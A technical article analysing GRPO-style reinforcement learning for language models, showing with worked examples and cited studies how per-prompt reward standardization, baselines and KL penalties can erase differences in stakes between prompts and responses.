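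Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out the policy that training converges to when the responses come from an old policy $\mu$ and nothing corrects for the difference between $\mu$ and the current policy. If the baseline $V$ equals the old policy's mean reward, the final policy puts all its probability on the response with the largest $\mu(y)\,(r(y) - V)$, unless there is a tie.

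Suppose the old policy gives the −100 response with probability 74.9%, the −99 response with probability 25%, and the refusal, which has reward 0, with probability 0.1%. The mean reward is −99.65. Probability times advantage is $0.25 \times 0.65 \approx 0.16$ for the −99 response and $0.001 \times 99.65 \approx 0.10$ for the refusal. The policy therefore ends up always giving the −99 response, although the refusal is far better.

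A baseline of −101, lower than every reward, avoids this. By the same theorem, the refusal's probability rises from 0.1% to about 7.5%, and each further round with fresh responses raises the average reward or leaves it unchanged. But −101 works because it is below the mean, and choosing a baseline below the mean doesn't require an absolute scale. For language models, Arnal and colleagues suggest a baseline slightly below each prompt's own mean.

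Cao and colleagues describe another solution, which is to subtract the KL penalty from each reward before centring. An already optimal policy then does not change, even when the responses come from an older policy. This works only if the baseline equals $V$ at the optimum, as the group mean does. The choice of baseline therefore matters when responses are reused, but neither solution requires the absolute level of the rewards.

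### Unanimous groups

If all eight responses to a prompt are equally catastrophic, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Eight perfect responses also have advantages of zero. When each response is independently acceptable with probability $p$ and the reward has only two values, the probability of a unanimous group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight, the chance that all responses receive the same reward is 0.8% when the success rate $p$ is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. The chance is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so success rates of 10% and 1% also give 43% and 92%. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies this calculation to safe and unsafe responses. If a model responds unsafely to a prompt 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight have no mix of safe and unsafe responses to compare.

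Bay and Yearick estimated how often groups are unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, using 64 recorded attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B. The formula gives a rate of 44% for groups of eight, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gives 43%. Groups of 64 would still be unanimous 17% of the time. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 11.2% of the problems, so larger groups may not help on those problems.

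The share of unanimous groups depends on how much success rates vary between prompts as well as on their average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four answers recorded during training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. All four answers were wrong in 55% of the groups and right in another 14.5%. If every problem had a success rate of 25%, about the model's average, only 32% of groups would have been unanimous. The actual total was 69.5% because most problems were much easier or much harder than that for this model.

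With centring, these zeros don't weaken the average update. The baseline proof covers every possible group, so the expected update is still $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient, however many groups are unanimous. The signal comes only from the mixed groups, which makes training noisier and wastes the computation spent on the unanimous ones.

*DAPO* deals with the waste through *dynamic sampling*, which discards unanimous groups and keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only mixed ones. Adding dynamic sampling, the last of several changes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 42% to 50%. The filter discards prompts whose eight responses are all catastrophic as well as those whose eight responses are all perfect.

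*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this filter biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and proposes generating more responses to hard problems instead, which would produce more mixed groups on them. But the filter has little effect on the balance between prompts, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. Replacing them mainly makes the update from the remaining groups larger.

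### Comparing with a fixed reference

A developer may want a rule that never reinforces responses below some standard, which requires an absolute level. Garg and colleagues set the baseline to the group mean or a threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, the −99 response in the opening example gets an advantage of −99 instead of +0.75. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, this method also distinguishes between the two kinds of unanimous group, since each response gets minus the threshold if all are wrong and still gets zero if all are correct.

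The effects on accuracy were small. When Garg and colleagues trained on coding problems, average accuracy was 65.5% on coding, compared with 67.1% for GRPO, and 61.7% on maths, compared with 60.2% for GRPO. When they trained on maths, accuracy was 61.5% on maths, compared with 63.0% for GRPO, and 47.2% on coding, compared with 47.0% for GRPO.

The threshold controls only the sign of the advantage. A negative advantage makes a response less likely, but the lost probability may go to another unacceptable response. Raising the baseline above the mean also conflicts with the advice of Arnal and colleagues, who recommend setting it below the mean for reused responses.

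A fixed reference doesn't work with the per-prompt divisor unchanged. Eight rewards of −100 have a standard deviation of zero, so with a reference of 0 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each advantage would be −100 million. Using a fixed reference requires removing the divisor or replacing it with one that isn't close to zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

Nie and colleagues remove both the group mean and the divisor. Their *Sign* advantage is $2r - 1$, so a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. They compared it with a method they call DrGRPO, but their version divides by the group's standard deviation, so it counts as per-prompt standardization here. With groups of four, Sign reached 73.8% on GSM8K and standardization reached 28.4%, compared with 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, with Sign at 85.8% and standardization at 81.7%. On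 MATH-500, a harder set of problems, standardization did better, at 32.3% to 29.3%, though Sign's three runs varied widely.

The 45-point gap for groups of four probably overstates the difference in mathematical ability. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues sampled many answers to 200 GSM8K questions and measured average accuracy. The untrained model scored 81.4%, the model trained with standardization 85.3% and the model trained with Sign 93.2%. The untrained model can evidently do most of the maths, yet it scored only 25.5% on the other test, so much of the 45-point gap may come from the form or length of the answers. The average direction of the update can't explain much of the gap, because Sign is equivalent to subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 and doubling the result, so its expected update points in the same direction as that of centring.

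Adding real wrong responses to a group may work better than adding imaginary ones with a fixed reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained models only on problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. One of their methods adds imaginary rewards of zero when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. With three such zeros, eight correct responses each get an advantage of +0.61. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 30.7 but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's from 38.7 to 35.9. Replacing two of the eight responses with wrong solutions that the model wrote on request worked better for both models, with scores of 31.5 and 41.2.

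*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) inserts up to four correct answers into groups in which every answer is wrong. A developer could likewise add a refusal to a group of catastrophic responses. If seven catastrophic responses each receive a reward of −100 and the refusal receives 0, their standardized advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, so training would favour the refusal without an absolute scale. However, the inserted refusal wouldn't be sampled from the policy, so the proof that centring is unbiased wouldn't apply.

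## What happens when some prompts matter far more than others?

A group of seven catastrophic responses and one refusal has the same standardized advantages whether the penalty for each catastrophe is 100 or 100 million. On a single prompt this does little harm, because the refusal still gets a higher advantage than the other responses. But a model trains on many prompts at once, and their updates can push its parameters in opposite directions. The size of the rewards ought to affect which way the parameters move, but per-prompt standardization removes that information.

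### What each prompt contributes

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out what GRPO maximizes when groups are very large. GRPO multiplies each response's advantage by the ratio of its probability under the new policy $\pi$ to its probability under the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which generated it. This turns an average over the old policy's responses into an average over the new policy's. In a very large group, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are practically those of the old policy on that prompt. If we write $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ for that standard deviation, the prompt contributes

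$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}$$

The numerator is the gain in expected reward, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. Multiplying all the prompt's rewards by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so raising the stakes this way doesn't increase the prompt's contribution. With centring alone, there is no denominator, and the contribution becomes 1,000 times larger.

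### Nine trivial prompts and one dangerous one

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which controls how often it answers confidently instead of hedging. On every prompt, the probability of a confident answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The training set has nine trivia questions, where a confident answer gets a reward of 1, and one question about a drug dose, where a confident answer gets a reward of $-1{,}000$. A hedged answer always gets 0. Training starts at $p = 1/2$.

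Raising $\theta$ increases $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The expected reward therefore rises by 0.25 on each trivia question and falls by 250 on the dose question. Centring adds these up:

$$9(0.25) - 250 = -247.75$$

The total is negative, so training makes the model less confident. For standardization, we first divide each term by its prompt's standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a trivia question and 500 for the dose question:

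$$9(0.5) - 0.5 = +4$$

Training now makes the model more confident. At other values of $p$ the two totals are $-991\,p(1-p)$ and $+8\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Neither changes sign, so centring produces a model that always hedges, while standardization produces one that never does. The expected reward summed over the ten prompts starts at −495.5. Centring raises it to 0, while standardization lowers it to −991.

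A batch-wide divisor would be about 158 here. It would shrink the centred total to −1.57 and leave its sign alone.

The result doesn't depend on large groups. All ten prompts have the same $p$, so a smaller group scales all ten standardized contributions by the same factor. Standardization gives these prompts equal weight, so two trivia questions outweigh the dose question however serious a wrong dose is. With centring, it would take more than 1,000 trivia questions.

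### When the model can tell the prompts apart

The conflict disappears if the model has a separate parameter for each prompt. Both rules then raise confidence on the trivia questions, lower it on the dose question and eventually reach the right policy.

The two rules still differ in what they fix first. Suppose each takes one step of the same total length, about 1.58, from $p = 1/2$. Standardization spreads the step evenly over the ten parameters, and the chance of a confident answer to the dose question falls from 50% to 38%. Centring applies almost the whole step to the dose question, and the chance falls to 17%. If training stopped there, the expected harm would be more than twice as large under standardization as under centring.

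Language models lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that $\theta$ for each prompt is the sum of a term shared by all ten prompts and a term specific to that prompt, and that both terms learn at the same rate. At the start, standardization pushes the shared term up by 4 and the dose question's own term down by 0.5, so the model becomes more confident about the dose. With small steps and large groups, the chance of a confident answer climbs from 50% to about 99% before the dose question's own term brings it back down. The model ends up with the right policy on all ten prompts, but its policy is much more dangerous along the way.

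A dangerous question outside the training set has no term of its own, so the model's answer to it depends only on the shared term. Standardization raises that term from the first step, whereas centring initially lowers it.

Ge and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of different GSM8K problems while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradients were nearly perpendicular at first, so improving performance on one problem hardly affected the others. The gradients became more coupled as training went on, but even late in training the cosines of the angles had a standard deviation of only about 0.13, whereas a cosine of 1 would mean identical directions. Real prompts therefore probably conflict much less than those in the one-parameter example. However, these were all school maths problems, so there was little reason for the model to answer one confidently and the next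 cautiously.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and difficulty

When rewards are 0 or 1, a prompt's standard deviation depends only on its success rate $p$, and equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, the expected update for the prompt is the gradient of $p$ divided by that number. The same factor appears when we differentiate an arcsine:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}} \cdot \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

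GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, and Bay and Yearick both explain. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms that without the division by each prompt's standard deviation, the objective is the average of $p$ for any group size.

Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO's objective also increases with $p$ when groups are small, so a higher success rate on a prompt always counts as an improvement. The two objectives differ only in how much improvement on one prompt offsets a loss on another.

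GRPO weights a small rise in a prompt's success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% or 95%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. Raising the success rate on an obscure trivia question from 1% to 2% therefore counts for about as much as raising it on a drug-dose question from 50% to 54%. The trivia question has the larger weight because the model nearly always gets it wrong. If a correct dose earned a reward of 1,000 instead of 1, the dose question's weight would still be 2.

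Bay and Yearick measured how this changes the balance of training on Big-Math. They added up the sizes of all prompts' expected updates and calculated the share from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, that share is 13.9% with centring and 24.7% with standardization. The share from prompts with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

The shift is much smaller with realistic groups, because extreme prompts often produce unanimous groups. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math, a separate parameter for each prompt, and groups of eight. Extreme prompts supplied 14.3% of the total update with centring and 17.0% with standardization. The extra weight did help the hardest quarter of the prompts, whose average success rate reached 99% with standardization and 88% with centring.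 Some of that lead may come from larger steps, since dividing by $\sigma$ at least doubles every advantage.

Ge and colleagues point out a limit on this effect. In a group of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two such prompts by a factor of at most about 1.5. There is no such limit on how much the division can shrink differences in stakes. If correct answers earn 1,000 on one prompt and 1 on another, it removes the whole factor of 1,000, even in groups of eight.

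### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Standardization has a further effect when training includes a KL penalty. GRPO's original design subtracts the penalty after computing the advantages, so the division applies to the reward but not to the penalty. If $D$ is the policy's distance from the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, a prompt contributes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\sigma} - \beta D = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\sigma D\big)$$

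up to a constant. In units of reward, then, the strength of the penalty is $\beta\sigma$, as Vojnovic and Yun observe. They note that it weakens as the policy settles on one answer and $\sigma$ shrinks. It also grows with the stakes. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 1,000 makes the penalty 1,000 times stronger in the same units, so the model has no more freedom to move away from its starting behaviour on a dangerous prompt than on a trivial one.

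This affects the final policy even when the model can treat every prompt separately. For a prompt with two possible answers and very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun solve for the probability that the trained model gives the better one. If the starting model gives it with probability $q$, the trained model gives it with probability

$$\frac{1 + 2\beta^2 q + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

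The difference in reward between the two answers does not appear in this formula. The next table gives the final probability of the worse answer for $q = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.04$, which was the default $\beta$ in Hugging Face's TRL library at the time. The centring column comes from solving the same equations without the division.

| Difference in reward | Centring only | Per-prompt standardization |
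| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 0.04% |

Standardization keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour on the high-stakes prompt than centring does, and lets it move further on the low-stakes one. The expected loss on the high-stakes prompt is 0.4 with standardization and 0.02 with centring. Lowering $\beta$ would reduce both figures in the right-hand column, but they would remain equal.

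These leftover probabilities also depend on the exact form of GRPO's penalty. The penalty estimates $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained policy's responses. The estimate is correct on average, but Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient used in training is that of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the starting model's responses. This second divergence grows without limit as the policy stops giving an answer that the starting model sometimes gives, so bad answers keep more of their probability. With centring and a reward difference of only 1, the intended penalty would multiply the odds of the worse answer by $e^{-25}$, or about one in 70 billion, while GRPO's penalty leaves that answer with a probability of 2%.

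Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, also find that GRPO's penalty has the wrong gradient. (They call the intended quantity "reverse KL", a name Vojnovic and Yun use for the KL divergence in the opposite direction.) Subtracting the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward gives the right gradient when the responses come from the current policy. In their experiments, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, methods with the right gradient did better on maths and on science questions outside the training domain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends putting the penalty in the reward until training libraries correct the estimate.

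However, Shah and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation. If a GRPO user subtracts the penalty from the reward first, the division applies to both. The strength of the penalty in reward units is then $\beta$ on every prompt, and a large reward difference can again move the policy further than a small one. But the penalty now affects the standard deviation too. Yao and colleagues object that this distorts the arcsine objective, and report that training collapsed with this placement. Under the optimality condition that Cao and colleagues give, the reward minus the penalty is also the same for every response. The standard deviation therefore approaches zero as the policy approaches the optimum, and the division magnifies the tiny differences that remain.

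Yao and colleagues' own method adds the penalty after standardization, so its strength in reward units remains $\beta\sigma$. This applies only to runs with a KL penalty. Ge and colleagues omit the penalty, citing studies in which training on right-or-wrong rewards was faster and more accurate without it.

### Do prompts deserve an equal say?

One possible argument for giving every prompt the same influence is that it is fair. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord make a similar argument in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* about how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory scores our options in its own units, so a theory with enormous scores could settle almost every decision even if we thought it very unlikely to be true. To prevent this, they want theories that we find equally credible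 to have an "equal say".

Their first argument is geometric. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. If we use straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so equal influence means equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to other rules. If we use the largest gap on any single option, equal influence means an equal range from worst to best.

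The second argument adapts the idea of voting power. If we become very slightly more confident in a theory, our decisions should improve by that theory's own standards, and the expected improvement should be the same for every theory. The paper proves that only equal variance achieves this.

Both arguments are about parties that disagree over the same options and have no common unit. Prompts are not rival views about what to do, and the developer can give them a common unit. The paper raises the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that if a decision is unimportant according to a theory, we should represent it that way. Its authors disagree about whether equal say is any evidence of how theories really compare. The objection is stronger for prompts because, unlike theories, they aren't claims that could be true.

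Treating people equally doesn't mean giving all their requests equal weight. A hospital that values every patient equally still treats a heart attack before a sprained ankle. So although the people behind the prompts do have a claim to equal treatment, a defender can't use that claim alone to justify weighting the prompts equally.

The philosophers also reject normalizing each decision separately, as GRPO does. They object partly because of the cycles described earlier, but more because no decision could then have higher stakes than another. Whether to lie, for instance, may matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a follower of Kant.

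A comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* describes the same fault in a different setting. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so more is at stake by its measure in a universe that can hold more people. Normalizing separately for each possible size of the universe gives the theory less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

Equal variance is also only one candidate for a fair rule. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator on the same project, found no normalization that was clearly superior in every way. Its main objection to equalizing variance is that the result can depend on details that are irrelevant under every theory, such as the colour of ink in a proposal.

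The argument has some force when a developer doesn't know how rewards on different prompts compare. One grader might score essays from 1 to 10 while another scores programs by the milliseconds they save. Equal variance is a reasonable starting point in that case, and it limits the damage if someone mistakenly sets a penalty of a million. But this only justifies one divisor per grader. A separate divisor for every prompt also removes differences in the spread of rewards between prompts scored by the same grader.

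### Is the division only a step size?

Ge and colleagues defend dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as an adaptive step size, based on a proof that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$, as a function of the model's parameters, is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. The division lengthens the steps where that limit is low.

The paper's main theorem bounds how large a prompt's gradient can remain after a given number of steps. GRPO's bound equals the bound for undivided updates multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the prompt's rewards during training. It is therefore tighter whenever that average, which can be at most 0.5, is below 0.4. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, this multiplier, averaged over prompts, ended at 0.28 on an easier part of GSM8K and 0.45 on a harder part. A tighter bound makes faster training plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since either method may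 train much faster than its bound implies.

The theorem assumes a single correct answer per question, a simple log-linear policy, and exact gradients. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are perpendicular, which rules out the conflict between the trivia questions and the dose question. Under that assumption, dividing out the scale of the reward is sensible. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 1,000 makes both its gradient and its curvature 1,000 times larger, so the best parameter step stays the same, but an update without the division could be far too long.

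When prompts share parameters, standardization can reverse the overall update because it multiplies each prompt's part by a different number. For example, it can turn −247.75 into +4. An ordinary step size can't do this because it multiplies the whole update by the same number.

The next table shows how far per-prompt standardization led in Ge and colleagues' experiments at 1.5 billion parameters. The figures are accuracies averaged over three runs.

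| Rule | GSM8K, easier part | GSM8K, harder part | MATH, level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-prompt standardization | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Centring with a batch-wide divisor | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| Centring only | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The lead disappeared at 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% with standardization, 85.4% with a batch-wide divisor and 86.1% with centring, and each figure varied by about 0.6 points between runs. Ge and colleagues suggest that this model had too little left to learn, since it solved 68% of the problems before training and the rest were of similar difficulty. In another 7-billion-parameter experiment, with harder training problems, standardization finished about 6 points ahead of centring on AMC, a set of competition problems not used in training, but each method was run only once.

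Every reward in these experiments was 0 or 1, so all the prompts had equal stakes. The results are evidence that weighting prompts by difficulty can help a small model learn maths, but the experiments didn't test what happens when a mistake on one prompt is far more serious than on another.

Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, a variant that keeps the division without changing the objective. It selects prompts with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides by that standard deviation as usual. The two effects cancel on average, so the expected update points in the direction that raises the average reward. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, a point more than centring. In the ten-prompt example, this rule would select the dose question 99% of the time, and the average update would correctly make the model less confident.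 Their current implementation would not do this, because it estimates each prompt's standard deviation from the share of correct answers, without accounting for the size of the rewards.

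## What happens to a single catastrophic response in a group?

When one response in a group is far worse than the others, its reward raises the group's standard deviation, which per-prompt standardization uses as the divisor. The divisor grows as the response gets worse, so no response in a group of eight can get an advantage below −2.65, however much harm it does. The larger divisor also shrinks the differences between the other seven responses' advantages, and it can make training favour a gamble that loses far more than it wins.

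### A limit on any one advantage

Take a group of $G$ responses with mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $d_i = r_i - \mu$ for each deviation from the mean. The deviations add up to zero, so $d_1$ is minus the sum of the others. The square of a sum of $n$ numbers is never more than $n$ times the sum of their squares, so

$$d_1^2 = (d_2 + \dots + d_G)^2 \le (G-1)(d_2^2 + \dots + d_G^2) = (G-1)(G\sigma^2 - d_1^2)$$

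The last step uses the definition of $\sigma$, which makes all $G$ squared deviations add up to $G\sigma^2$. Moving the $d_1^2$ terms to the left gives $G d_1^2 \le (G-1)\,G\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{|d_1|}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

For a group of eight, the limit is $\sqrt 7 \approx 2.65$. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$. This makes the standard deviation slightly larger and lowers the limit to $(G-1)/\sqrt G$, or 2.47 for a group of eight.

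Statisticians call this result Samuelson's inequality, and outlier tests have to allow for it. The threshold for Grubbs' test given in a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, contains the factor $(N-1)/\sqrt N$. The common rule of flagging any value more than three standard deviations from the mean cannot flag anything in a group of ten or fewer.

A response reaches the limit when all the others have equal rewards, even if its own reward is only slightly lower. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and $k$ correct answers among $N$, each wrong answer gets a standardized reward of $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$. A single wrong answer in a group of eight therefore gets $-\sqrt 7$, so a slip on a trivia question can be penalized as heavily as any catastrophic response in a group of that size.

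Cesista (2025), in *GRPO's Main Flaw*, objected to this early on. He argued that very low rewards carry information when a task has several sources of reward, and that training should severely punish the responses that receive them.

The limit on an advantage's magnitude depends on what the software treats as a group. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks of up to 50 steps, with four attempts at each task. The software computed the mean and standard deviation over the individual steps of all four attempts, which gave up to 200 values. This raised the limit from 1.5 to about 14, and Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. But the limit grows only with the square root of the group size, so a group would need more than 10,000 members for one response to reach an advantage of −100.

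### The other seven responses

The next table shows a group with four good responses (reward 1), three mediocre ones (reward 0) and an eighth response whose reward varies.

| Eighth reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the eighth | Good | Mediocre | Gap between good and mediocre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.70 | −1.98 | +0.90 | −0.54 | 1.44 |
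| −10 | 3.53 | −2.62 | +0.50 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| −1,000 | 331 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 | 0.003 |

The loss grows a hundredfold between the last two rows, but the catastrophic response's advantage changes by only 0.02. Meanwhile, the gap in advantage between good and mediocre responses shrinks by a factor of 94. When the loss $L$ is much larger than the other reward differences, the standard deviation is about $L\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/L$.

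The proportions within the last group are still correct. The severity is lost when training adds this group's update to updates from other groups, whose divisors are much smaller.

Mediocre responses get a positive advantage in the last two rows because the catastrophic response lowers the mean below zero. Centring has the same effect: in the last row, it gives good responses an advantage of +125.5 and mediocre ones +124.5. But centring keeps the gap between them at 1, as in every other group, and the large pushes shared by both cancel out on average.

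A catastrophic response can also raise the advantage of a less severe failure almost to that of the good responses. In a group with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −100 and −10,000, the −100 response gets an advantage of +0.35, and the responses with reward 1 get +0.38.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that the differences between the other responses' advantages vanish as one reward becomes extreme. They also measured the effect on 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers to maths problems, scored by a learned reward model. They changed one reward in each group and compared the other 15 advantages with their original values. A shift of about 4.7 points left 14.5% of the original contrast between those answers, and a shift of about 18.6 points left 3.6%. Both shifts are very large for this reward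 model, whose typical standard deviation within a group was 0.165.

If disasters are rare, this masking does little harm by itself, because other groups for the same prompt still show which responses are good and which are mediocre. The limit on the disaster's own advantage is more serious, because only the groups that contain a disaster have any information about how bad it is.

### When the update points the wrong way

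Consider a coding agent that can run a database command with or without making a backup first. The safe response, with a backup, always gets a reward of 0. The bold response saves time and gets 1, except that one time in a hundred it destroys the data and gets −1,000. Its average reward is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -9.01$$

so the agent should always make the backup. Let one parameter $\theta$, the logit, set the probability of a bold response, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Training starts at $p = 1/2$ with groups of eight.

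The expected reward is $-9.01p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $-9.01\,p(1-p) = -2.25$. Centring subtracts the group mean, which multiplies this slope by 7/8 and gives an average update of −1.97, so training makes the agent less bold.

For standardization, we have to average over the groups that might occur. Each response contributes its advantage times the slope of its log-probability, which is $1-p$ for a bold response and $-p$ for a safe one. If the advantages of the bold responses add up to $S$, those of the safe responses add up to $-S$, so the group's update is

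$$\frac{(1-p)S + pS}{8} = \frac{S}{8}$$

In a group of eight with $k$ bold responses and no disaster, each bold response has a standardized reward of $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$, and these sum to $S = \sqrt{k(8-k)}$. When four of the eight responses are bold, $S$ is 4 and the update is +0.5.

If one bold response is a disaster, it gets about $-\sqrt 7$. Each of the other seven gets about $+1/\sqrt 7$, whether it is bold or safe, because the disaster has masked the differences between them. Then

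$$S \approx -\sqrt 7 + \frac{k-1}{\sqrt 7} = -\frac{8-k}{\sqrt 7}$$

With four of each kind, $S$ is about −1.51 and the update is −0.19, so the disaster cancels less than half of one ordinary group's update. With centring, the update is +0.25 for an ordinary group and −62.3 for the group with the disaster, which cancels the updates from about 250 ordinary groups.

The number of bold responses follows a binomial distribution, and each one avoids disaster with probability 0.99. Averaging over groups with at most one disaster gives

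$$\frac18 \sum_{k=1}^{7} \binom{8}{k}\frac{1}{2^8}\left[0.99^k\sqrt{k(8-k)} - 0.01\,k\,(0.99)^{k-1}\,\frac{8-k}{\sqrt 7}\right] \approx 0.446 - 0.006$$

The table splits the average update by whether the group contains a disaster. Groups with two or more disasters change the total by only about −0.0001.

| Groups | Share of groups | Centring only | Per-prompt standardization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
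| No disaster | 96.1% | +0.21 | +0.446 |
| At least one disaster | 3.9% | −2.18 | −0.007 |
| Total | 100% | −1.97 | +0.44 |

Standardization pushes the agent to take more risk. Raising the loss from 1,000 to a million would change the centred update to about −2,187 but leave the standardized one at +0.44. The standardized update is also positive at every other value of $p$ between 0 and 1, so training would continue until the agent never made a backup. With a loss of 1,000, its average reward would fall from about −4.5 to −9.01.

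At $p = 1/2$, the average advantage over all groups is about +0.91 for a bold success, −0.88 for a safe response and −2.61 for a disaster. The disaster is therefore 1.7 below the safe response, and the success is 1.8 above it. On average, training penalizes losing the data about as much as it rewards saving some time, although in the original rewards the loss was 1,000 times as large as the gain.

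Under per-prompt standardization, how often disasters happen matters much more than how bad they are. In groups of eight, the update at $p = 1/2$ still slightly favors bold responses when one in four of them loses the data.

### Why very large groups get the sign right

In an infinitely large group, a prompt's divisor is the same every time, so it can't change the sign of the prompt's expected update. In the backup example, the divisor is about 70.6 and the expected update is −2.25/70.6, or about −0.03.

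In a group of eight, the divisor is at most 0.5 when no disaster occurs and about 331 when one does. The division therefore gives ordinary groups at least 660 times the weight of groups with a disaster, before any averaging. *TAP* (2026), a paper on safety training, repeats the common description of GRPO as optimizing the mean reward. In small groups, that description can be wrong even about the direction of the update on a single prompt.

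This reversal requires at least three reward levels, because GRPO counts any higher success rate as an improvement when rewards are right-or-wrong. Right-or-wrong rewards still leave some bias in the advantages, but it changes only the size of the update. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that in mixed groups, the average standardized advantage of a correct answer differs from its value under the policy's true mean and standard deviation.

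The next table shows how slowly the update in the backup example approaches its limit.

| Group size | Centring only | Per-prompt standardization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1.13 | +0.245 |
| 8 | −1.97 | +0.44 |
| 64 | −2.22 | +0.34 |
| 500 | −2.25 | +0.01 |
| 1,000 | −2.25 | −0.03 |
| Infinite | −2.25 | −0.03 |

The average standardized update gets the correct sign once groups reach about 560 responses. At that size, about 6% of groups still contain no disaster, and their updates of about +0.5 balance the small negative updates of the rest. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which is large by current standards, but the update is still strongly positive at that size. Rarer disasters require larger groups, because a group must almost always contain one.

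Even the correct update is weak. In a large group, an evenly split 0/1 prompt gives an update of 0.5, about 16 times the size of the backup prompt's −0.03, so the 0/1 prompt dominates if the two share parameters. Making the loss larger hardly helps, because the backup prompt's update never exceeds about 0.035 in size.

These calculations are for a policy with one parameter, but similar ones have predicted the behaviour of a real model. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports on a 9-billion-parameter model that chose among four answers of different quality, with a bonus for answers that differed from the rest of their group. No formula gives the policy at which standardized training would settle, so the researchers found it numerically for groups of four and eight. The trained model's probability for each answer ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

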